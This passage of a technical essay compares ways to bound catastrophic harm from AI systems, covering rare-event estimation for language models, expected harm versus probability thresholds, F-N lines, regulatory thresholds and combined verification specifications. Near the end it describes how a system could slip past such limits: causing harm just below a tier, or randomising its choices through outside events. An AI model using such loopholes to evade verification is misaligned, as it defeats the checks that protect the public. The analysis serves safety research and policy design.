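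Importance sampling was more accurate, and both groups of methods beat direct sampling. But importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. The search would fail, although the probability is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

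Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and tokens and found that this failure is common in practice. For the rarest tokens, the importance-sampling methods often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted the estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know.

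Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks the rare event into a series of less rare ones. If a tenth of activations pass the first level, a tenth of those pass the second, and so on, nine levels reach a probability of one in a billion. The method samples from a fitted distribution of activations, so its estimates are only as accurate as the fit. They were closer to the truth on average than those of the method that recombines activations, which tended to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens. But the recombination method scored better when the researchers penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates. A developer who wants an upper limit on harm has reason to prefer the estimates that are too high, but none of these methods supplies such a limit, because each produces a best guess that can be too high or too low.

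Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied whole responses in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, giving 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For the safest model, Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

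To avoid taking 10,000 samples each time, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its activations, sampled from that version and reweighted the results. Their estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough for probabilities around 0.0001. The comparison provides little evidence about smaller probabilities because they left out requests for which 10,000 direct samples produced no harmful answer. Finding no harmful answer in 10,000 samples only shows that the probability is below about 0.0003.

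They also had another language model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 0.000000000005, and for one rewording it was 0.0015, about 300 million times higher. Nobody could confirm the first figure by direct sampling, because producing a single harmful answer would take hundreds of billions of attempts. An estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk when users phrase the same request in many ways.

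Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the risk from a large number of requests by testing a small number. They used extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. They found each request's probability of producing the unwanted output and converted it to a score. For the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as that score rises. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores and extended it to forecast, for example, how risky the riskiest of 100,000 requests would be from a test of 1,000.

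For misuse involving dangerous chemical and biological substances, they forecast three quantities and compared the forecasts with results from larger samples:

- The highest probability for any single request. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, about fiftyfold, although 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time.
- The share of requests whose probability exceeds a threshold. With 1,000 test requests, the average error was about sixfold.
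- The probability that at least one of up to 500,000 requests produces the output, which they call aggregate risk. With 1,000 test requests, the average error was about twentyfold.

Aggregate risk is the closest of these to test 1, with requests in place of steps. With a typical error of twentyfold, a forecast of 0.0005 could mean a true value of 0.01, ten times the limit. The forecasts were still much better than those from a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores. In most of these tests, the unwanted output was one specific sentence, because its probability takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key term, the average error in the highest probability was only about 1.5-fold, but those probabilities were larger and so easier to estimate.

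| Work | What it estimates | Closest bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and Hilton | probability that a random input leads to a given token | probability threshold for one step |
| Parulekar and Liu | the same | probability threshold for one step |
| Angell and colleagues | probability of a harmful answer to a given request | probability threshold for one answer |
| Jones and colleagues | aggregate risk over many requests | probability threshold over a horizon |

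None of them estimates expected harm, the probability of staying within a harm budget, or a quantile of harm. Jones and colleagues compute quantiles of the probabilities for different requests. These quantiles describe how risky the worst requests are, but not the size of the harm.

Importance sampling already computes a weighted average of yes-or-no verdicts, so a small change to the formula, replacing each verdict with the answer's cost, would let it estimate expected harm. Angell and colleagues' judge already grades harm on five levels, which they reduce to a yes or a no. But the unsafe model has to produce the highest-cost answers often enough, and a vector that makes a model generally less cautious may not ensure that. If the sample misses one extremely high-cost answer, the estimate could leave out most of the true average.

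### Whether such small probabilities are knowable

The results above support the sceptical view that nobody can know probabilities this small for an advanced AI system, so it makes no difference which bound a regulator chooses. Every bound takes probabilities from the world model or from tests. Tests can support a limit of 0.001 per period, but a limit of one in a million takes 3 million runs without a failure under unchanging conditions. Because even one real catastrophe is unacceptable, developers would have to run most of the tests in a simulator, whose accuracy is then in question. Conditions won't stay the same either. Dalrymple and colleagues, who favour guarantees, say one should assume they will change, because powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations. On the sceptical view, a proven probability of one in a billion mostly reflects the modellers' assumptions.

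Supporters of guarantees reply that a developer doesn't need to know the exact probability. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish ordinary uncertainty, which can be expressed as probabilities, from Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can justify any particular probability. Under Knightian uncertainty, the verifier can use a set of world models and require the bound to hold in every one. If engineers believe that a valve fails with a probability somewhere between 0.00001 and 0.0001, the verifier uses whichever value gives the worst result. The resulting bound, say a probability of harm of at most 0.001, holds as long as the truth lies within the set. This is weaker than an unconditional bound, but outsiders can examine the set and object to what it leaves out.

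Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the sceptical objection applies to every safety strategy, since each relies on some assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that they are accurate enough to support a limit of one in a million. Their other reply is that an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans only if the world can be modelled accurately. That may be true of deliberate takeover, but accidents don't require reliable planning. The accurate model might also exist only inside the AI, where people can't audit it.

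*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* makes a narrower objection to the harm bound of Bengio and colleagues, which takes the highest risk under any sufficiently plausible theory. It argues that if the true theory is missing from the candidates, the guarantee provides no bound, not even an approximate one. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent data, the weight of evidence then settles on the candidates closest to the truth. This gives little reassurance, because a theory can fit ordinary data best and still be badly wrong about a rare disaster.

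Even if the true theory is among the candidates, the guarantee can fail with a probability δ that the developer chooses. For an overall limit of 0.001, δ has to be smaller than that. If δ is 0.0005 and the true theory started with 1% of the total weight, the guardrail has to check every theory that holds more than about 0.000005 of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. In a set that large, at least one theory is likely to predict harm from almost any action. In Bengio and colleagues' experiment with the exploding machine, the guardrail that used the largest set rejected almost every action. The guardrail that used the smallest set allowed frequent explosions and usually underestimated the risk of an action whose true chance of causing an explosion was 0.5.

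A conservative set of models is therefore less likely to leave out the truth, but it makes the policy less useful, and somebody still has to judge how likely the truth is to lie outside the set. How precise that judgement must be depends on the bound. If the largest possible loss is 10 million units, a policy that is harmless in every model in the set meets test 1 when the chance that the truth lies outside the set is at most 0.001. To guarantee test 2, that chance has to be at most 0.0000005.

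## Which bound suits catastrophic harm from AI

The right bound for catastrophic harm depends on what makes a catastrophe bad and how much we can trust the estimates. In this section, one unit of harm is one death, so a harm state is an event that kills at least 1,000 people, and the largest possible loss is the world's population, about 8 billion.

### The case for a probability threshold

The best argument for limiting the probability of extinction rather than its average cost is that extinction can happen only once, and nobody could make up for it afterwards. An insurer, by contrast, can plan around average losses because it covers thousands of cars, and the premiums of lucky drivers pay for the accidents of unlucky ones.

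Setting a probability threshold also doesn't require deciding how bad extinction would be. Extinction might be 8 billion times as bad as one death, or far worse because it also prevents all later generations. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists the value of a human life and the value of future generations among the judgements that make it hard to set an acceptable level of risk. People who disagree about these values can still agree that the probability of extinction should be very small.

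Under a probability threshold, a system can't make up for a risk of catastrophe by doing good elsewhere. Suppose a regulator limits expected deaths to 5 more than there would be without the AI system, and a medical system saves 100,000 lives in every run. That system could have about a one in 80,000 chance of causing extinction and still meet the limit, because the lives it saves would offset the expected deaths. A separate limit on the probability of extinction would stay the same however many lives the system saved.

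Campaigners for "red lines" in AI want uncompromising limits of this kind. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea to international humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints, which forbid some acts whatever the benefits. A probability threshold is less absolute, since it permits any probability of extinction up to the limit. But a limit of zero would forbid almost everything, because nearly any action has some chance of contributing to a disaster.

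### The case for expected harm

Expected harm makes sense even for an event that can happen only once. The expected number of deaths is the sum of every living person's probability of dying because of the system. Someone with a one-in-a-million chance of dying has much the same reason to object whether or not everyone else would die in the same event.

A threshold at 1,000 deaths treats 1,000 deaths and 8 billion alike. A system that kills 1,000 people with probability 0.001 and one that kills everyone with probability 0.001 both pass test 1, but the first has 1 expected death and the second has 8 million. Test 2 allows 5 expected deaths, so it limits the probability of extinction to about 6 in 10 billion, which is 1.6 million times stricter than test 1's limit.

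Expected harm also gives different dangers a common unit. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company could hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same level of risk, and so spend its safety budget consistently. They add that risk estimates would allow this even without a threshold.

The main objection is that very small probabilities of very large losses can dominate the average. Decision theorists call a rule fanatical if, for any certain harm and any probability, however tiny, the rule would accept the harm to avoid that probability of some large enough loss. Suppose a modeller counts everyone who would never be born after an extinction and puts the loss at a million billion lives. Someone then suggests a far-fetched way a warehouse robot could end the world, with a probability of one in 100 billion. The robot's expected harm is 10,000 lives, so it fails test 2. A robot that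 kills 4 people in every run could still pass if nobody has suggested such a scenario for it.

Fanaticism arises only if losses can grow without limit. If the loss can't exceed 8 billion deaths, the far-fetched story adds only 0.08 expected deaths and the first robot passes. Dalrymple and colleagues exclude unbounded scores, so that a system can satisfy its specification completely, but they allow bounded reward functions. An expected-harm limit therefore fits their framework if the modeller states the largest possible loss. That figure determines how much extinction counts, and people who disagree about the value of future generations will also disagree about the figure.

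Regulators often avoid fanaticism by ignoring risks whose probability is below a cut-off, called a de minimis criterion. *Why De Minimis?* (Adler 2007) describes these criteria as widespread in US risk regulation. They work badly for extinction. With a cut-off of one in a million, regulators would ignore an extinction risk that amounts to as many as 8,000 expected deaths. An analyst could also bring a risk of one in 100,000 below the cut-off by dividing it into 20 scenarios of one in 2 million each.

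Another response is to make each additional death count for less as the total rises. But the traders in Armstrong and Brigo's model weighed their losses this way, which led them to accept rare, enormous ones. Making the cost grow faster than the loss would fix that, but it would give even more weight to tiny probabilities of enormous losses. No single cost function seems to solve both problems.

### The case for the whole curve

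Kaplan and Garrick treat risk as a full set of scenarios, and on that view a single probability or an average leaves out information that people need. Two people who disagree about how much worse 8 billion deaths are than 1,000 can each work out the answer they care about from the same exceedance curve, but not from the average alone.

A regulator still has to turn the curve into a rule for accepting or rejecting a system. The usual method is to plot the frequency of accidents with at least N deaths against N, and to require the curve to stay below a line. Høj explains in *F-N Criterion lines* what the slope of the line means when both axes are logarithmic. With a slope of 1, a tenfold increase in deaths reduces the allowed frequency tenfold, so the expected deaths per year are the same at every point on the line. With a slope of 2, the same increase reduces the allowed frequency a hundredfold,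 which expresses a strong aversion to large accidents.

The Dutch nuclear regulator uses the steeper slope. According to Koessler and colleagues, its limit for accidents that kill 10 × N people is 0.00001/N² per year, which is one in 100,000 per year for 10 deaths and one in a billion for 1,000. Extended to 8 billion deaths, the limit would be about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ per year, and nobody could produce evidence that a system meets it.

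Regulators also disagree about where to set the limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. A regulator copying the standard from another industry could choose between limits that differ by a factor of 100,000.

The best-known criticism of these lines is in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997). Its first objection is that a line can give unreasonable results because whether a system passes depends only on the worst point on its curve. Suppose the line allows 1/N accidents per year with N or more deaths. A system whose only accidents kill 10 people and happen 0.11 times a year fails with an average of 1.1 deaths a year, while a system whose curve follows the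 line up to 1,000 deaths passes with an average of about 7.5.

They also object that the lines are inconsistent. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example with the same line. One system has 0.1 accidents a year, each killing 10 people, and another has 0.01 accidents a year, each killing 100. Both are exactly on the line. Now suppose a regulator judges the two together and doubles the allowance.

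| Deaths at least | Combined accidents per year | Combined allowance | Share of allowance used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 50% |

Each system uses its whole allowance when the regulator judges it alone, but the pair uses only 55%. An operator who owned both could therefore add more risk by asking for a joint assessment. Evans and Verlander prefer to minimise expected disutility, meaning the average harm from accidents. Averages add up consistently, since each system causes 1 death a year on average and the pair causes 2.

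This is a strong argument against judging systems by the line alone, but limiting only the average would still allow all the deaths to come in one enormous accident. A disutility that gives extra weight to large accidents would help, but it would also make the tiny probabilities in the warehouse example matter more. A regulator can instead keep the line as an outer limit and add a limit on the average.

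### Whether limits reward ignorance

Operations researchers raised a different objection to probability limits in the 1970s. Suppose a developer thinks an action's probability of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 0 or 0.0018. The average is 0.0009, so the action passes a limit of 0.001. A free and perfectly accurate test could reveal the true probability, but half the time it would show 0.0018, and the limit would then forbid the action. A developer who wants to take the action therefore does better by not running the test.

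Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, found an example of this kind in chance-constrained programming, a branch of optimisation that limits the probability of breaking a constraint. In his example, information had negative value, and perfect information was worth even less than a sample. This is strange because someone who maximises expected benefit can always ignore free information, so it can't hurt them.

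The dispute lasted more than a decade. Charnes and Cooper defended chance-constrained programming against Blau in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975). In *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981), Hogan, Morris and Thompson compared it with models in which the decision-maker can pay to correct a bad outcome later, and concluded that it was "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Charnes and Cooper replied in 1983 that this criticism relied on a contrived example and analyzed it incorrectly.

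Jagannathan tried to remove the problem by replacing the limit with a utility function, which penalizes breaking the constraint instead of forbidding it. In the example above, suppose the action adds 1 to utility and a catastrophe subtracts 1,000. Without the test, the action has an expected utility of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. With the test, the developer acts only if the probability of catastrophe is 0, which gives an expected utility of 0.5, so the test adds 0.4.

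LaValle (1987) objected that the new problem isn't equivalent to the old one, so it doesn't refute Blau. The example supports this. If the action were worth 2, the developer would go ahead even after learning that the probability was 0.0018, because 2 − 1.8 is positive. A price gives the developer a reason to learn the truth, but it no longer works as a limit. Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, used one of Jagannathan's examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information under a chance constraint.

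A limit on expected harm has the same problem. Suppose the catastrophe would kill 5,000 people. Expected deaths are then either 0 or 9, with an average of 4.5, so the action passes test 2. If we then learned that the figure was 9, the action would fail. The problem comes from applying a fixed limit again after new information arrives, not from stating the limit as a probability.

A regulator could apply the limit only once, to the developer's whole plan. The plan "take the action whatever the test shows" has an overall probability of harm of 0.0009, so it passes, and the developer has no reason to avoid the test. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) generalizes this idea with a "risk-to-go" that carries the remaining allowance forward, so that later decisions agree with the original plan.

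For catastrophes, this solution is worse than the problem. After a bad test result, the developer could take an action with a known 0.002 probability of killing thousands of people, because the plan counts only half of that probability. The people at risk gain nothing from the fact that the test could have gone better. Re-imposing the limit protects them, because the test then lowers the overall probability of a catastrophe from 0.0009 to 0. Information has negative value here only because the developer's objective leaves out the harm.

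It makes more sense to keep re-imposing the limit and remove the reward for not testing. A regulator can require the test, or it can judge an untested action by the higher figure, 0.0018, so that the action fails until a test supports a lower figure. The second option gives the developer a reason to run the test. A verifier that requires a bound to hold in every plausible world model has the same effect.

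When applied to ordinary risks, this kind of caution can divert money from measures that would save more lives. In *The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser criticise agencies that regulate health risks for relying on assumptions that give high estimates. If one set of assumptions implies 1 cancer case per 100,000 people and another implies 10, they write, most agencies would use the second even if it were much less likely to be accurate. If the higher estimate had a 10% chance of being right, the average would be 1.9 cases per 100,000, less than a fifth of the agency's figure. The case for caution is stronger for extinction, because nobody could correct an underestimate afterwards.

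Even when tests are required, a company has an incentive to report low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or make companies divide the work among separate assessors, so that no one assessor controls the result. For a biological attack, for example, each assessor could estimate how much the AI system helps with one stage, such as acquiring or releasing the weapon.

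### What regulators and developers use now

Older industries have numerical limits for several of these formulations. Koessler and colleagues report that in the US, a failure that prevents an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Many regulators use one in a million per year as the figure for individual risk.

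A limit on each person's risk doesn't scale well to AI. If an AI system could affect everyone, an annual limit of one in a million per person would allow 8,000 expected deaths a year, whether people died separately or the system had a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing extinction.

Two US state laws define a catastrophe without setting a probability. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, defined as risks of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This resembles test 1 without the 0.001. Putting 50 people next to $1 billion also implies a rough exchange rate of $20 million per person, so even a harm-state definition involves some pricing. SB 53 counts property damage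 per incident, so ten incidents that each cost $900 million would stay below its $1 billion threshold, just as policy C's small losses stay below the limit for a harm state.

The EU's AI Act requires the measures in its codes of practice to account for the severity and probability of systemic risks. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, leaves developers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk, mainly as tiers of model capability.

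Sixteen developers also signed voluntary commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, which include setting thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". In practice, most rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). These serve as a proxy for risk but don't specify how likely or severe the harm would be. Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of three companies and found little in common.

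| Rule | What it limits | Closest formulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US aviation | probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing | probability threshold |
| UK nuclear | each person's probability of death | probability threshold per person |
| Dutch nuclear | frequency of accidents of each size | exceedance curve |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | contribution to an event above a stated size | harm state without a probability |
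| Google DeepMind, cyber | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | expected harm without a number |
| OpenAI, cyber | what the model can do, at two levels | capability, no limit on harm |
| Anthropic, cyber | no threshold in the February 2026 policy | none |

A model could cross OpenAI's lower threshold, "High", without crossing Google DeepMind's, because a dangerous ability need not lead to much expected harm. For example, few attackers might have access to the model, or their targets might be well defended.

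*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another framework, which starts from a list of outcomes that the developer wants to prevent. Each outcome has to be plausible, catastrophic, and "instantaneous or irremediable". These outcomes resemble harm states from which a run can't recover. The developer then assesses how far its AI would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. The word "uniquely" weakens the limit considerably, because if two companies release equally dangerous models, neither model uniquely enables a threat scenario.

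Many developers judge marginal risk, the increase in risk over some baseline, which causes similar trouble. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that they choose different baselines. Suppose ten companies each release a model that adds 0.0001 to the probability of a catastrophe, compared with the previous company's model. Each can truthfully report an increase of 0.0001, although the probability rises by 0.001 in total. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company might even act recklessly because it expects its competitors to do so.

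Koessler and colleagues would like regulators to set limits on risk itself. For now, they want these limits only to inform decisions, because risk estimates for frontier AI are unreliable. They think the limits are mainly useful for helping to set capability thresholds, which are easier to test. They note that a twelve-month horizon would fit the business year, but a terrorist group might need several years to build a biological weapon, so the resulting deaths would fall outside the limit.

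Anterola and colleagues take up this proposal and use expected harm as the basic quantity for misuse. For each route to harm, they multiply attempts per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the average harm of a success. They then subtract the expected harm without AI. For example, suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $2 million, for a total of $200 million. If AI raises attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 2%, the total becomes $600 million and the added harm is $400 million. A further factor adjusts for how the developer releases the model. It is 1 for public access through the company's servers, lower for restricted access, and can be higher if anyone can download the model.

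Their calculation shows that such a limit would be difficult to apply. They put the global cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An AI system that added $1 billion would raise the middle estimate by 0.2%, which is far too little to detect given that uncertainty. They describe their other inputs as illustrative assumptions. For biological weapons they found too little evidence to propose any number, and for AI that automates AI research they replaced expected harm with a test of whether progress has sped up. Using an average harm per successful attack also obscures the rare attack that costs a thousand times more than usual.

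### A combined specification

Each formulation protects against something that the others miss, so a specification for catastrophic harm should combine them. The following version for the running example has three parts:

- **Tiered probability limits.** Cumulative harm reaches 1,000 with probability at most 0.001, 1 million with probability at most 0.000001, and 1 billion with probability at most 0.000000001.
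- **A limit on lesser harm.** Average cumulative harm is at most 5, where each run counts for at most 1,000.
- **A condition on the final state.** If a specified shutdown procedure takes over after step 100, the tiered limits still hold when the total includes all later harm.

The cap of 1,000 in the limit on lesser harm prevents fanaticism, because an extinction scenario can add at most 1,000 times its probability to the expected harm. The tiered limits cover larger losses, so nobody has to agree on a numerical value for extinction.

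| Policy | Reaches 1,000 | Reaches 1 million | Capped average | Final state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | pass | fail | pass (0.5) | pass |
| B | fail | pass | pass (4) | pass |
| C | fail | pass | fail (1,000) | pass |
| D | pass | pass | fail (900) | pass |
| E | pass | pass | pass (0) | fail, if shutdown can't prevent the loss |

In this table, the final-state column covers only harm after step 100. The combination rejects all five policies, but would accept at least one if the regulator dropped either of the first two tiers, the capped average or the final-state condition.

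### Checking several limits together

How the verifier checks the combined limits depends on whether the developer wants to test every policy or find a good one. If every policy must meet the limits, the verifier can check each limit separately and get the same answer as checking them together. Checking a known policy is just as simple, because the verifier only has to compute each quantity and compare it with its limit.

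Finding a good policy is harder, because one policy may meet the first limit and another the second, while no policy meets both. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) studies this problem. In its example, a system chooses one of three actions, and the goal is to reach two targets.

| Action | Probability of reaching target 1 | Probability of reaching target 2 |
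| --- | --- | --- |
| a₁ | 0.6 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| a₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose a system must reach target 1 with probability at least 0.55 and target 2 with probability at least 0.25. No single action meets both requirements. A system that tosses a fair coin to choose between a₁ and a₃ reaches the targets with probabilities of exactly 0.55 and 0.25.

Their method uses a linear program like the one for expected harm, with one more inequality for each requirement. Solving it takes time polynomial in the size of the model, and either gives a policy that meets all the requirements or shows that none exists. The policy may have to choose at random and depend on what happened earlier in the run.

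The method can also compute a trade-off curve, which shows how much of one goal a developer must give up to get more of another. If usefulness is one of the goals, a regulator could see how much it would drop each time a safety limit is tightened. The exact curve can have too many corners to list, but Etessami and colleagues show how to approximate it efficiently to any chosen accuracy.

This method can check the combined specification once the model includes a step counter and a running total of harm. The capped average is a weighted sum of the probabilities of the possible totals, so the bound on it is also a linear inequality. The verifier can continue the run through the shutdown procedure to check the final-state condition.

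A running total of up to 1 billion would make the model impossibly large, but the verifier can use coarser units for the higher tiers, again rounding up. For the limit at 1 million, rounding up to the next thousand adds at most 100,000 to the total over 100 steps, and the running total needs only about 1,000 values. Units of a million work the same way for the limit at 1 billion. If the verifier checks every policy, it can handle each tier in a separate model. To find one policy that meets all the tiers, it has to keep all the totals in the same model, which then grows much faster.

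### Exploits that survive the combination

A system can still cause harm just below a tier. For example, a policy that kills 999,999 people with probability 0.0009 stays within the limit at 1,000, never reaches 1 million, and has a capped average of 0.9, but its expected number of deaths is about 900. Under the three tiers, expected deaths can reach about 2,000. If the regulator set a limit at every power of ten from 1,000 to 1 billion, with the same rule that the probability can't exceed one divided by the number of deaths, the maximum would fall to less than 70.

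The limit at 1 million also permits a policy that chooses at random, in one run out of 10,000, to take an action with a 1% chance of killing a million people. A regulator could require the limit to hold again after each of the system's own random choices. But the system could then base its decision on an outside event, such as the last digits of a share price, which would count as ordinary chance in the world model. Preventing this completely would mean requiring the limit to hold again after every event, which would also rule out careful systems that run into rare emergencies.

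The risk also grows with the number of systems. If a thousand independent systems each have a 0.000001 probability of killing a million people, the probability that at least one does so is about 0.001. Koessler and colleagues describe a smaller version of this problem in US rocket launches, where the regulator first limited explosive debris, toxic release and blast to 0.00003 each, then replaced those limits with a combined limit of 0.0001. An AI regulator could likewise set a total limit and divide it among developers and verification periods, but it would need authority over every developer, including those in other countries.

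The combination does not protect against mistakes that its parts share. Every limit uses the same record of harm, so they all miss any effect the modeller left out. They also rely on the same world model. The one-in-a-million error per step considered earlier leaves a probability of about 0.0001 uncovered, which is 100 times the limit at 1 million deaths and 100,000 times the limit at 1 billion.

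For the highest tiers, a computed probability isn't enough. Developers would have to keep the system from being able to cause such losses, for example by giving it no access to laboratories that can make pathogens. The verifier would then have to show that the barrier holds even if the rest of the world model is wrong. This proof would depend on fewer assumptions, though people can still be persuaded or paid to carry something across a barrier.
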